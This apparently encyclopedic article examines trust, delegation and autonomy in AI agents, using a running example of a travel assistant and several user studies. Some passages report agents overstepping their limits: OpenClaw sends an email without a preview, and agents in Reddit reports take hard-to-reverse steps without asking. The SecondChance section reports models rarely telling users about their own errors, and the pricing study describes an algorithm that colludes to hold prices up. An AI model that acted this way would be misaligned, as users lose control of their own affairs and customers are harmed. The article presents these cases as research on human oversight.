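# Trust and delegation of authority to autonomous AI agents

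## What it means to give an AI agent authority to act

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending an email, running a command, changing a file or paying a bill. An advisory system only recommends or informs, and a person makes the decision and carries it out. Anyone who uses an agent therefore has to decide which actions it may take in their name and how closely to watch it. The agent's authority is what the user has entitled it to do, which is often much less than what it is technically able to do.

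There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company, which makes the Claude models and sells agents built on them, classed systems as agents if they had tools. The idea of handing work to software is much older, and the change is mostly in the instructions. Mittal, Neville and colleagues point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) that earlier automation worked within a fixed set of actions and a predefined workflow. An agent gets a vague instruction in ordinary language and has to work out the details.

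Suppose Ruth connects an assistant to her mailbox, her calendar and her payment card. A conference organiser writes to ask whether she can speak in Denver in March. The assistant reads the message, checks the date, drafts a reply and sends it, then finds a flight and a hotel and pays for both.

Companies were selling such agents by late 2026. Meta's Muse sends emails, books travel and makes payments, according to *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* (Revell, 2026). Booking.com has an agent for trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). OpenAI says its personal agent schedules meetings, arranges travel and debugs computer systems (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*).

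Google announced Gemini's Task mode on 17 November 2026. *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an example from Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, who asked Gemini to book a car service. Gemini found two dealerships on the map, rang both at once, waited on hold, booked a slot and put it in the calendar in under five minutes. It disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI. It can also pay through Google Pay, and the user can set a hard spending cap. Most of these descriptions come from the sellers, so they show what the products are for but give little evidence of how often they work correctly. Travel and shopping also get more publicity than their share of use justifies, since nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled on its public platform were for software engineering.

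### The loop, and where a person can enter it

The language model inside Ruth's assistant produces text, and a surrounding program, which Anthropic calls the harness, turns some of that text into actions. According to Anthropic's glossary, the harness provides file access and memory, runs commands, checks permissions and runs the loop that chains actions together. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes the same cycle from the programmer's side. The model evaluates the request, calls a tool, receives the result and evaluates again, until it returns a final answer instead of another tool call.

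In Ruth's case, the first call fetches the organiser's email. The model receives the text and calls up the calendar. The calendar shows a free day, so the model calls a flight search, and it continues this way to the payment page. Each result shapes the next call, so nobody, including Ruth, can list the actions in advance. Errors also carry over from one call to the next. If the organiser wrote "3/12" to mean 12 March and the model reads it as 3 December, the assistant will find, choose and pay for a flight on the wrong day.

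A person can intervene at four points. Before the task, Ruth can word the request narrowly, cap the spending or review the agent's plan. Before an action, the harness can pause the agent and show her a permission prompt to allow or refuse that one action. During the run, she can interrupt and redirect the agent, and it can also stop to ask her a question. Afterwards, she can read what it did and undo whatever can still be undone.

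Ruth's choice among these controls matters because a spending cap would not catch the wrong date, while a prompt at checkout would, provided that it shows the date and she reads it. She can interrupt the assistant only if she is at the screen. Checking afterwards depends on the airline's refund terms and on the assistant's own account of what it did. Mittal and colleagues observe that a user who delegates leaves the agent discretion over how to interpret the task, which actions to take and how to report them. The discretion over reporting is a problem for anyone who plans to check at the end. In their study of 73 experienced users, the failures that participants rated as most severe were also the ones they rated as hardest to notice. Participants were rating described scenarios, so the study did not measure detection rates, but the ratings are still a reason not to rely on the final check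 alone.

The designer of an AI agent decides how often it should ask the user for input. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) imagine a designer who is unsure whether her coffee-ordering agent should ask for input often, do the whole job and send a summary, or do something in between. After reviewing eleven agents announced in 2024 and 2025 and interviewing eight practitioners, they made user control one of the four main headings in their taxonomy of design considerations.

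### Trust, reliance, delegation and permission

When people say they "trust" an assistant with their mail, they may mean that they feel comfortable with it, that they use it, that they let it make decisions, or that they once ticked a box giving it permission. Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about another.

*Trust in automation*, a widely cited review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a machine or a person) will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Lee and See also quote what they call the most widely accepted definition, in which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This second definition is closer to an intention than an attitude, but both require that the person has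 something to lose. Ruth trusts her assistant if she accepts that it could embarrass her in front of the organiser and expects that it won't.

Reliance is observable behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. On Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so isn't worth the trouble. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that a person may also have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, one student called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because nobody else was available at two in the morning. Another trusted the teaching assistants'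 knowledge but avoided asking them, so as not to be a bother. These few interviews show that people sometimes rely on what they don't trust and avoid what they do, but not how common this is.

In delegation, one party hands a decision to another, whose choice then takes effect. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes delegation as assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. Delegation therefore raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

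Some researchers use "delegation" more broadly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) separates delegation from consultation but counts it as delegation when a user adopts an AI's proposed answer or accepts a suggested line of code. That usage is too broad for agents. When Ruth reads a reply the assistant drafted and clicks "send", she has made the decision, even if she gave it little thought. She delegates when the assistant's choice takes effect without her having to approve it.

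Permission is a technical setting in the harness. Anthropic describes several such settings for Claude Code. The user can approve actions by hand, confine the tools to a sandbox (an isolated environment that keeps dangerous actions from affecting anything outside it), or set a flag that turns off all permission prompts. These settings determine what the software can do but don't specify what Ruth wants done.

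Each of the four can occur without the other three. Trust can occur alone, for example, when Ruth is quite sure that the assistant would handle her mail well, but her employer blocks the connection and so it never handles any.

A person can rely on an AI assistant without trusting it or giving it authority to act. Suppose a traveler pastes two itineraries into a chat window and asks which leaves enough time to change planes. She doubts the assistant's arithmetic, but the airline's desk has closed, so she goes by the answer and buys the ticket herself. She has relied on the assistant, but she hasn't handed over the decision or given it access to any of her accounts.

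An example of delegation on its own is harder to construct. Ruth's firm requires her to let the assistant choose her hotel, and a travel clerk books whatever it picks. Ruth has a low opinion of its taste and has quietly reserved a refundable room elsewhere. The assistant's choice still takes effect, even though she neither trusts nor depends on it and it has no access to her mail or her card.

It is easy to find a realistic example of permission on its own. When Ruth installed her assistant, she clicked through a screen that let it send mail and charge her card, and she has since used it only to ask about the weather in Denver. It could write to everyone in her address book, though she has never asked it to and has forgotten that it can. Of the four cases, this is the one to worry about, because the assistant has real access that nobody meant as authority.

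These distinctions also affect how to interpret usage data. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code more often turn on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking first, and thought this suggested that their trust had grown steadily. It added that some of these users may simply have been adjusting the product to their preferences, since by default it asks for approval of each action. Researchers cannot tell from a log of settings whether a user turned on auto-approve out of trust or preference.

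### Two scales of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person directing or approving the step. Engineers defined levels of autonomy long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines, which runs from the human doing everything to the computer acting and ignoring the human. The middle levels include arrangements familiar to users of AI agents, such as a computer that suggests one option and carries it out if the human approves.

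Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) considered a single level of automation per machine too coarse, so they split the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and let the level differ for each. Ruth's assistant gathers information at a high level, since it reads every message without asking, and its analysis of which flights fit around her other appointments is nearly as automatic. Suppose it then narrows a hundred flights to three and recommends one, which is around the middle level for deciding, and waits for her click before paying. An average of the four levels would not show whether the assistant can pay without her approval, which is probably what she cares about most.

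Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels of automation more seriously than anyone expected. Critics object more specifically that a single scale from manual to automatic makes it seem that more automation always means less human control. Treating the functions separately partly addresses this objection, because a person who no longer reads every email may keep more control over the few decisions that matter.

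*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role the user plays.

| Level and user's role | How the work divides | Ruth's trip to Denver |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on demand | Ruth searches for flights and asks the assistant to summarise the fare rules |
| L2, collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | Ruth writes to the organiser while the assistant looks for hotels |
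| L3, consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences; the user steers through feedback | The assistant plans the trip and asks whether she prefers an early flight or an extra night |
| L4, approver | The agent turns to the user only for blockers, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature | The assistant picks the flight and the hotel, then asks for a yes to the purchase |
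| L5, observer | The user can watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch | Ruth learns from the log that she is going to Denver |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. They treat it as a deliberate choice, separate from how capable the agent is. They also distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps checking with its user has a lot of agency and little autonomy. So the same model with the same tools could be placed in any row of the table, and no one has to move an agent down the table because its model has improved.

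The proposed test fits this definition badly. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent passes, and assigns the level based on the least involvement it needed. This measures how much help an agent needs, which is largely a matter of capability, but the level was supposed to record how much involvement the developers had designed in.

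Ruth's assistant is harder to place on this scale than the table suggests, because its level depends on the task. It is at L4 for purchases and at L2 for a delicate letter to her manager, which it drafts and she rewrites. It may answer routine invitations without consulting her. Even if she turned on auto-approve for everything, the assistant would fall short of L5 on a strict reading, because she could still interrupt and redirect it, while the user of an L5 agent can only switch it off. The boundary between L4 and L5 is also blurred because, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, the two levels carry similar risks when a simple approval is the only difference between them.

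The scale is nonetheless in use. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which covers agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five roles and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher levels. An organisation that applied it to an assistant like Ruth's would do better to grade each kind of action separately. If it must give the whole assistant one level, the cautious choice is the level of the most autonomous action it is allowed to take, even if most of its work is drafting.

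## How trusting an agent to act differs from trusting its advice

Ruth's assistant could recommend a flight to Denver or buy one, using the same model and the same timetables. Most people would be warier of letting it buy. It isn't obvious why they should be, since the assistant is no worse at choosing flights when it also pays for them. The usual justification runs as follows:

1. Any assistant sometimes makes mistakes.
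2. When it only advises, a mistake has no effect unless a person decides to follow the advice and carries it out.
3. When it acts, its choice takes effect without that decision, unless someone adds a check such as a permission prompt.
4. The decision to follow advice settles two questions: whether the advice is right, and whether to do the thing at all.
5. So a person who lets an assistant act has to settle both questions some other way, usually in advance and often without knowing what the action will be.

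Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, identify a kind of AI between advising and acting alone, which acts unless a human overseer overrides it. A quick way to tell advice from action is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If Ruth ignores a recommendation to buy a ticket, nobody buys it, but if she ignores a notice that the assistant will buy the ticket in ten minutes, the assistant buys it.

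A user can agree with an assistant's advice and still choose not to act on it. Suppose an assistant recommends a flight that Ruth thinks is excellent, but she doesn't buy it because she is waiting to hear whether her daughter's recital falls in the same week. She doesn't have to explain this to the assistant, or even remember to mention it. An agent with equally good judgment about flights would have bought the seat. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) describe the user's problem in these terms in *Assistant or Actor?*, and the students in their study regretted some actions that the agent took without a preview, even when they rated the output a success.

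A model's influence can depend heavily on whether it advises or acts. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of £97 to give to charity, either after chatting with a language model, after chatting with a person, or with no advice. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole sum all 20 times. Yet the people it advised donated no differently from the others, apparently because the model accommodated their views as they talked. If it had controlled the money, it would presumably have donated all of it.

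None of this proves that acting is worse than advising, because people also reject good advice. Let *e* be the chance that the assistant's choice is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong choice goes through, and *c* the chance that the person catches it. Let *r* be the chance that she turns down a good choice, and *G* what that costs her. The expected loss is *eL* if the assistant acts and *e*(1 − *c*)*L* + (1 − *e*)*rG* if it advises. Keeping the decision therefore pays only when

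*ecL* > (1 − *e*)*rG*.

Suppose Ruth reviews each flight her AI assistant chooses before the assistant books it. A wrong ticket costs her $400. She catches half the errors but also rejects one good flight in ten, which costs $40 each time. If the assistant errs 5% of the time, her review saves an average of $10 per booking and costs $3.80. If the assistant errs 1% of the time, it saves $2 and costs $3.96, before counting her time, so a sufficiently accurate assistant should book the flight without asking her.

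Estimating *e* is difficult. A choice can be wrong because the flight is bad or because Ruth didn't want a flight bought, and only the first kind of error appears in the assistant's record as an advisor. It might have recommended a hundred good flights, forty of which she had private reasons not to take. That record is good evidence of how well it picks flights but poor evidence of how well it would judge when to buy one.

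### Three hard cases

Suppose Ruth has booked every flight the assistant recommended for two years and no longer looks at the details. She still makes the final decision, but she catches none of its errors (*c* is zero), so she should require the same accuracy as if it were already buying the tickets. She is still better protected than if it were, because she can stop following its advice tomorrow without finding a setting to change. The assistant can also do only as much damage as she is willing to carry out, so it could recommend a terrible flight but couldn't write to the organiser and cancel her talk.

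Suppose the assistant drafts a reply to the organiser and Ruth clicks "send" without reading it. She hasn't formally delegated anything, but she has decided only that a reply should go to this person now, and has in effect left the wording to the assistant. The opposite was true of Pochampally and colleagues' students, who could be content with what the agent produced and still object that it had acted. Used this way, a "send" button protects against messages Ruth didn't want to send at all, but does very little about messages that say the wrong thing.

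The difference between trusting an agent to act and trusting its advice is hardest to see when everything the agent does can be undone. If an agent books flights for Ruth and she can cancel them free of charge, checking a booking afterwards is largely as good as checking it first, which is why reversible tasks are a sensible place to start delegating. But if she forgets to check, the booking stands, whereas a recommendation she forgot to read would have had no effect. The agent is as safe as advice only if its user reliably reviews what it has done before anyone else relies on the result.

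### What advice studies and delegation studies measure

Researchers have mostly studied advice and delegation with different instruments. Advice studies typically use what psychologists call the judge-advisor framework: a "judge" gives an initial answer, sees an advisor's recommendation and gives a final answer. If the answers are categories, researchers can count how often people switch to the advisor's answer, a measure that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction. If the answers are numbers, they can compute the weight of advice:

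weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (recommendation − initial answer).

Someone who forecasts sales of 100, sees a recommendation of 140 and settles on 116 has given the advice a weight of 0.4, which is fairly ordinary. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found average weights of 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, but the results depend on the method of calculation. A regression that pooled all the rounds, giving more influence to those where the advice was far from the first forecast, gave weights of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, so the company's AI had the highest weight instead of the lowest.

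In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and could revise their portfolio. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the two recommendations. About 81% of participants revised, and 95% of those moved towards the advice, on average about halfway.

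A person either lets an agent buy a flight or doesn't, so delegation studies usually record only whether the person keeps the choice or gives it up. Some researchers use payments to get a finer measure. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf vary how much people are paid to cede control to an algorithm, which shows how strongly they want to keep control.

A judge also sees a recommendation before deciding how much weight to give it, whereas a person who delegates commits to choices she hasn't seen and must rely on a general expectation of how good they will be. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were substantially more likely to hand it the decision. A weight of advice of 0.4 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular willingness to delegate. Someone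 who gives advice that weight might hand over the whole decision on a busy day, or might refuse because she wants her own judgment to keep its 0.6 weight.

Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024), in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, note that people reject decisions by algorithms more often than decisions by humans, while many prefer algorithmic advice to human advice. They criticize the field for lacking shared definitions and measures of its terms. The two findings can both be true if people object less to an algorithm giving advice than to it making the final decision. Their 2020 review of 84 experiments, *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?*, had already listed the algorithm's agency among the influences on aversion. The cleanest test would compare how the same people respond to the same AI as an adviser and as a decision-maker.

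### From consulting to acting

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, came close to such a test. They recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain, measured their values with a questionnaire, and built three AI advisors for each of them. One advisor agreed with the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons, one only in its recommendation, and one only in its reasons. Participants read all three advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend an anxious friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a presentation. A participant who valued friendship above achievement would see one advisor recommend the party because the friend needed her, another recommend it because it would show composure under pressure, and a third recommend staying home because she would be too exhausted to comfort anyone.

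Participants then considered six new tasks: a quarrel with someone close, a hostile public comment, an apology, a $1,000 charity donation, a pile of job applications and the moderation of a forum. For each task they said which advisor, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act for them. They refused every advisor in 12% of the choices about consulting and 38% of the choices about acting, a difference of 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 32). The kind of task made little difference. Participants refused to let any advisor act in 37% of choices on the three personal messages and 40% of choices on the three tasks that mainly affected other people.

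These are shares of choices, and few people refused on every task. Seven of the 121 would not consult any advisor on any task. Twenty-eight would not let any advisor act on any task, while the other 93 let one act at least once.

The refusal rate for drafting was 27%, between 12% for consulting and 38% for acting. Consulting and acting used the same six tasks, but drafting used five different ones, in which a friend had asked for advice and the participant could either write back from scratch or let an advisor produce a draft to review and edit. The three rates therefore can't be read as a steady rise in refusal as the AI gets more control. The lower willingness to accept a draft than to consult may reflect how people feel about machine-written advice to friends. Park and colleagues advise caution about comparisons with drafting.

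The comparison between consulting and acting is sounder, but it also has problems. For the personal tasks, the question about acting was whether an advisor could "write and send" the message. Someone who refused may have objected to a machine-written apology no matter who sent it. Both questions also appeared on one screen, one above the other, which may have encouraged participants to answer them differently. Finally, every choice was hypothetical. Participants who turned the AI down didn't have to write the apology themselves, and those who accepted didn't risk sending a friend a bad one, so it is hard to say whether people would be more or less willing to let an AI act in practice.

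Participants were little more willing to let an advisor act when it agreed with them. When only choosing whom to ask about the dilemmas, they favoured the advisor that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite option (40% of choices, against 31% for the one that shared both their reasons and their conclusion). That preference faded on the new tasks, where the fully agreeing advisor led the contrarian one by 6.7 points for consulting, 8.9 for drafting and 1.6 for acting, though none of these leads was statistically significant. The lead was smallest for acting, so the results don't support the idea that people like a devil's advocate while the decision is theirs and want a loyal agent once it isn't. Among people willing to let an advisor act, each of the three advisors got about a third of the choices. Even when an advisor shared their values and conclusions, participants refused to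 let it act far more often than they refused to consult it, which is consistent with the argument that getting the answer right settles only one of the two questions.

### A pricing game with real money

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) paid 300 participants in laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam according to their choices. They paired the participants as rival sellers of an identical product. In each round, both sellers chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The cheaper seller sold to all 60 customers, none of whom would pay more than 4, and sellers who tied split the customers. If both charged 4, each earned 120. If one charged 3 and the other charged 4, the cheaper seller earned 180 and the other earned nothing. Each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round. Participants played five games and were randomly re-paired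 before each new one.

The algorithm on offer had learned its strategy by playing against other algorithms. It starts at a price of 4 and stays there as long as both sellers do. If the rival undercuts it, it drops to 1, then returns to 4 once both sellers have charged 1 in the same round. Two copies of it hold the price at 4 indefinitely. This collusion benefits the sellers at their customers' expense.

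One hundred participants always set their own prices. Another hundred could accept the algorithm's recommended price, which was already filled in, or change it in each round. The last hundred could outsource pricing to the algorithm, but doing so bound them to its prices until the game ended.

| Condition | Used the algorithm, first game | Last game | All games | Average market price, first game | Last game |
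|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | – | – | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Recommendation, can override | 86% | 77% | 83% | 2.09 | 2.22 |
| Binding outsourcing | 70% | 47% | 53% | 3.16 | 2.72 |

Participants adopted the algorithm more often in every game when they could override it. Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% across both conditions and all five games, and it fell over time in both conditions. Outsourcing raised prices in the first game, but by the last game prices were lower in both algorithm conditions than among people who had no algorithm. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a collusive algorithm to raise prices.

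Under outsourcing, some players who set prices by hand repeatedly undercut rivals who used the algorithm. They charged 3 to undercut it, charged 1 in the next round to reset it, and then undercut it again. This earns the undercutter an average of 105 per round, less than the 120 from leaving the price at 4, so Normann and colleagues attribute it to a wish to beat the other player. It happened in 44 of the 127 markets where a person played against the algorithm. The people who had adopted the algorithm in those 44 markets earned about 21 per round, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets, and could do nothing about it until the game ended. Many of them didn't outsource again.

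When the algorithm only made recommendations, participants signed up for it and then often ignored it. They followed a recommendation to charge 4 only 50% to 79% of the time, depending on the game, and they also departed from the low prices that would have reset the market. When both sellers used the recommendations, each earned about 69 per round, compared with 120 when both had outsourced, and their customers benefited. The freedom to override made people more willing to adopt the algorithm, but it cost them over 40% of what the algorithm could have earned them. In terms of the earlier inequality, they rejected good choices too often for their check to be worthwhile. Experiments on forecasts that users may modify have also found more use and less accuracy.

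The first-game gap, 86% for recommendations against 70% for outsourcing, is the result that best carries over to an assistant that manages a calendar. Participants were randomly assigned to a condition, played for real money, had the same algorithm, and had not yet met a human opponent. The gap is reasonable evidence that people accept an algorithm more readily when they keep the power to correct it. However, the two choices differed in commitment as well. Participants who accepted a recommendation were not bound by it, while those who outsourced gave up control of every price in the game with no way to stop, a commitment few everyday agents require.

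The later decline is much less relevant to ordinary delegation. Participants stopped outsourcing largely because a rival could take advantage of their commitment, and an agent managing a calendar faces no rival. The game also didn't test whether people thought the algorithm should have acted at all, because a price had to be set in every round. Participants only had to judge whether it had picked the right one. The closest everyday parallel to the game is an agent that bargains or trades for its user, since the other side may work out its strategy and exploit it while the user is away.

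## Reversibility, stakes and visibility to others

Ruth can fairly safely let her assistant book a flight that she can cancel for free, provided she spots any mistake in time. Many of its other actions are less safe, for different reasons. Reversibility is how fully, cheaply and quickly someone can undo an action's effects after noticing the error. Stakes are how much harm a wrong action does if nobody corrects it. External visibility is whether the action reaches people or systems outside the user's own workspace. An action can rate high on one of these properties and low on another, though people tend to group all three under "risk".

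| The assistant's mistake | Can Ruth undo it? | Loss if nobody corrects it | Who else sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the slides for her talk, which she backed up last night | Yes, except for today's changes | Weeks of work | Nobody |
| Emails the organiser the wrong title for the talk | No, though she can send a correction | Some embarrassment | The organiser |
| Buys a refundable ticket for the wrong day | Yes, until the refund deadline | $400 | The airline's booking system |
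| Publishes a post about the talk before the organiser has announced it | Partly: she can take the post down | The organiser's goodwill | Everyone who has read it |
| Puts a client's confidential plans on a public web page | No: deleting the page doesn't retrieve the copies | Possibly her job | People she may never identify |

Ruth can restore her deleted slides from the backup but can't take back an embarrassing email, even though losing weeks of work on the slides would matter far more. Without the backup, the deletion would be irreversible but still invisible to everyone else. Actions that other people see and Ruth can completely undo are much harder to find, because she can't make people forget what they saw.

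### Degrees of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes. Reading a user's calendar has no effect. Editing a private file is restorable if the user has the earlier version. Buying a ticket that the user can return for a small fee is compensable, meaning that a further action can reach a state the user accepts at a known cost. Closing an account that only customer support can reopen is hard to recover from, and sending confidential plans to a stranger is irreversible.

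They set three strict conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of everything the assistant did might meet only the first condition. A backup doesn't meet the last condition after a leak, because outsiders have already seen or received the information.

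Reversibility can change with time as well. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) began with three grades of reversibility for actions in phone apps, but workshops with twelve specialists persuaded them that this was too simple. Some messaging apps let a sender retract a message for only two minutes. A shopper can cancel an order with a tap before it ships, but has to return the goods afterwards. Even a successful reversal can leave traces, such as a confirmation email or an entry in a document's editing history. According to *POLAR* (2026), research on automated planning has moved from a yes-or-no definition of reversibility to a graded one.

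People find these grades hard to apply. When Zhang and colleagues had two trained annotators label each recorded action, the pair agreed on its reversibility only 55.5% of the time. They agreed 95% of the time on its overall impact, meaning whether they would let an agent do it automatically, after confirmation, or not at all. Reversibility had more categories, which probably explains part of the gap. Waghmare and Sufi had a similar problem with a registry of 536 agent tools. Their draft labels, written with AI help, classed as irreversible 115 of the 203 tools that change anything. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, also with AI help, only 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a more severe class. Anyone who lets an agent take "reversible" actions without approval should therefore check who classified them.

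### The expected loss from a wrong action

Suppose the assistant has already done the wrong thing. Let *D* be the damage if nobody corrects it, *r* the chance that someone notices and undoes it in time, and *U* the cost of undoing it. The expected loss is

*L* = (1 − *r*)*D* + *rU*.

If a wrong booking costs Ruth $200 unless she cancels it for $5, and she catches and cancels nine in ten, she loses an average of 0.1 × $200 + 0.9 × $5 = $24.50 per wrong booking. If she can't cancel, *r* is zero and she loses the full $200. With an assistant that gets 5% of bookings wrong, her average loss per booking is about $1.23 in the first case and $10 in the second.

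The formula shows why price alone is a poor guide to what an agent should be allowed to do. Suppose Ruth would catch 99% of mistakes on a $2,000 trip and cancel them for $5 each. Her expected loss per mistake is $24.95, almost the same as for the $200 booking or a $25 purchase that she can't return. But that figure is an average, and one mistake in a hundred on the trip would cost her the whole $2,000. If she couldn't absorb that loss, she would have good reason to be stricter about the trip than the formula suggests.

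Catching more errors usually saves more than making them cheaper to undo. In the $200 example, raising *r* from 0.9 to 0.95 saves $9.75 per mistake, while halving the cancellation fee saves $2.25. The value of *r* depends on when Ruth notices the mistake. If she catches 90% of wrong bookings within a week but only 40% before a 24-hour refund window closes, *r* is 0.4 and her expected loss is $122 per mistake.

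There are reasons to think *r* is often low. If the participants in the study by Mittal and colleagues were right that the worst failures are the hardest to notice, *r* is smallest where *D* is largest. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did those who only found it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, but people who missed a failure wouldn't know they had experienced it, so the ratings from those who reported one may be too optimistic.

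Ruth can't count on the agent to notice its errors for her, either. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own in simulated applications, and restarted up to 12 models from the moment after each one. Such errors often trigger no warning. For example, an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line gets an ordinary success message. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of runs without help and 27% with a repair plan. Some of the errors were impossible to fix, but even on the customer-service and scripted tasks where the researchers had demonstrated a fix, the best model with a plan recovered only 54% of the time. In customer-service runs without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error 74% of the time, while no other model did so more than 6% of the time.

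Dokme and colleagues also examined 30 sequences of actions step by step to find when repair became impossible. They could identify that point in nine sequences, and each time it was the wrong action itself. In 14 others, the error could still be fixed at the end. In the nine, noticing the error sooner would not have helped, and only a check before the action could have. The sequences came from scripted requests in simulated applications, so the results are a poor guide to refund deadlines or to how soon a colleague reads an email.

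Visibility affects every term in the formula, though it has no term of its own. If the organiser reads a wrong email before Ruth does, *r* is zero. Ruth's embarrassment adds to *D*, and the apology that goes with any correction adds to *U*.

### Five tasks and an email

The email is also what bothered the students in the experiment by Pochampally and colleagues, the most direct study of how these properties affect people's trust in an agent. The researchers surveyed 64 students at Virginia Tech and chose 20 computer science undergraduates who had used ChatGPT but not OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Each student gave OpenClaw the same five tasks in the same order, with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent on seven scales from 1 to 5.

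| Task | Researchers' labels | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low stakes, reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate stakes, irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate stakes, reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low stakes, reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
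| Find the final version of an assignment and check for missing material | High stakes, irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted the agent to ask before acting significantly more for the email than for any other task. They also trusted it significantly less with the email than with the deadline, the internships or the assignment. How much supervision the agent needed and how much students wanted to check the result did not differ significantly between tasks. Pochampally and colleagues concluded that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone don't have this effect.

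OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first. When the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task, all 20 students mentioned the lack of a check before sending, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Yet most thought the email was adequate or good. One student wrote that "it did a good job with the information provided" but that sending without a check was risky. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for regretting that an agent acted without authorization even though the result was good. They distinguish it from disappointment at a bad result and from "automation surprise", in which something the cockpit automation did correctly confuses pilots.

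The expected-loss formula counts only wrong actions, so it leaves out delegation regret. Ruth could regret that her assistant sent a good email because she had wanted to decide for herself that it was ready. In the schedule task, eight students had a milder form of the same feeling when they were surprised to find that OpenClaw had saved a file in their folder. Outside the laboratory, 276 (4.2%) of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues extracted from Reddit posts involved a similar complaint, that an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, though forum complaints don't show how common the problem is.

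The study is better evidence that students wanted a preview than that they felt regret, which it had no scale to measure. The 20 mentions came from a question asking for the most confusing or risky aspect, which gave every student a reason to name one. The task was to send an email, so in one sense the students had authorized it. One student acknowledged this but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". That view is coherent, but it suggests that asking for an email to be sent and approving its text are separate decisions, which the phrase "acted without authorization" blurs. A cleaner measure of regret would count the students who gave the email the highest rating but still wished it hadn't been sent.

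### Was it irreversibility?

The argument about stakes rests mostly on the comparison between the email and the assignment, which is weaker than it looks. Handing in the wrong version of an assignment would be serious and hard to undo, but the student would take that step later, not OpenClaw. OpenClaw only identified a file and looked for missing material, and the student could check the answer before acting on it. In the terms of the previous section, the agent was advising, so it isn't surprising that students saw little need for it to ask permission.

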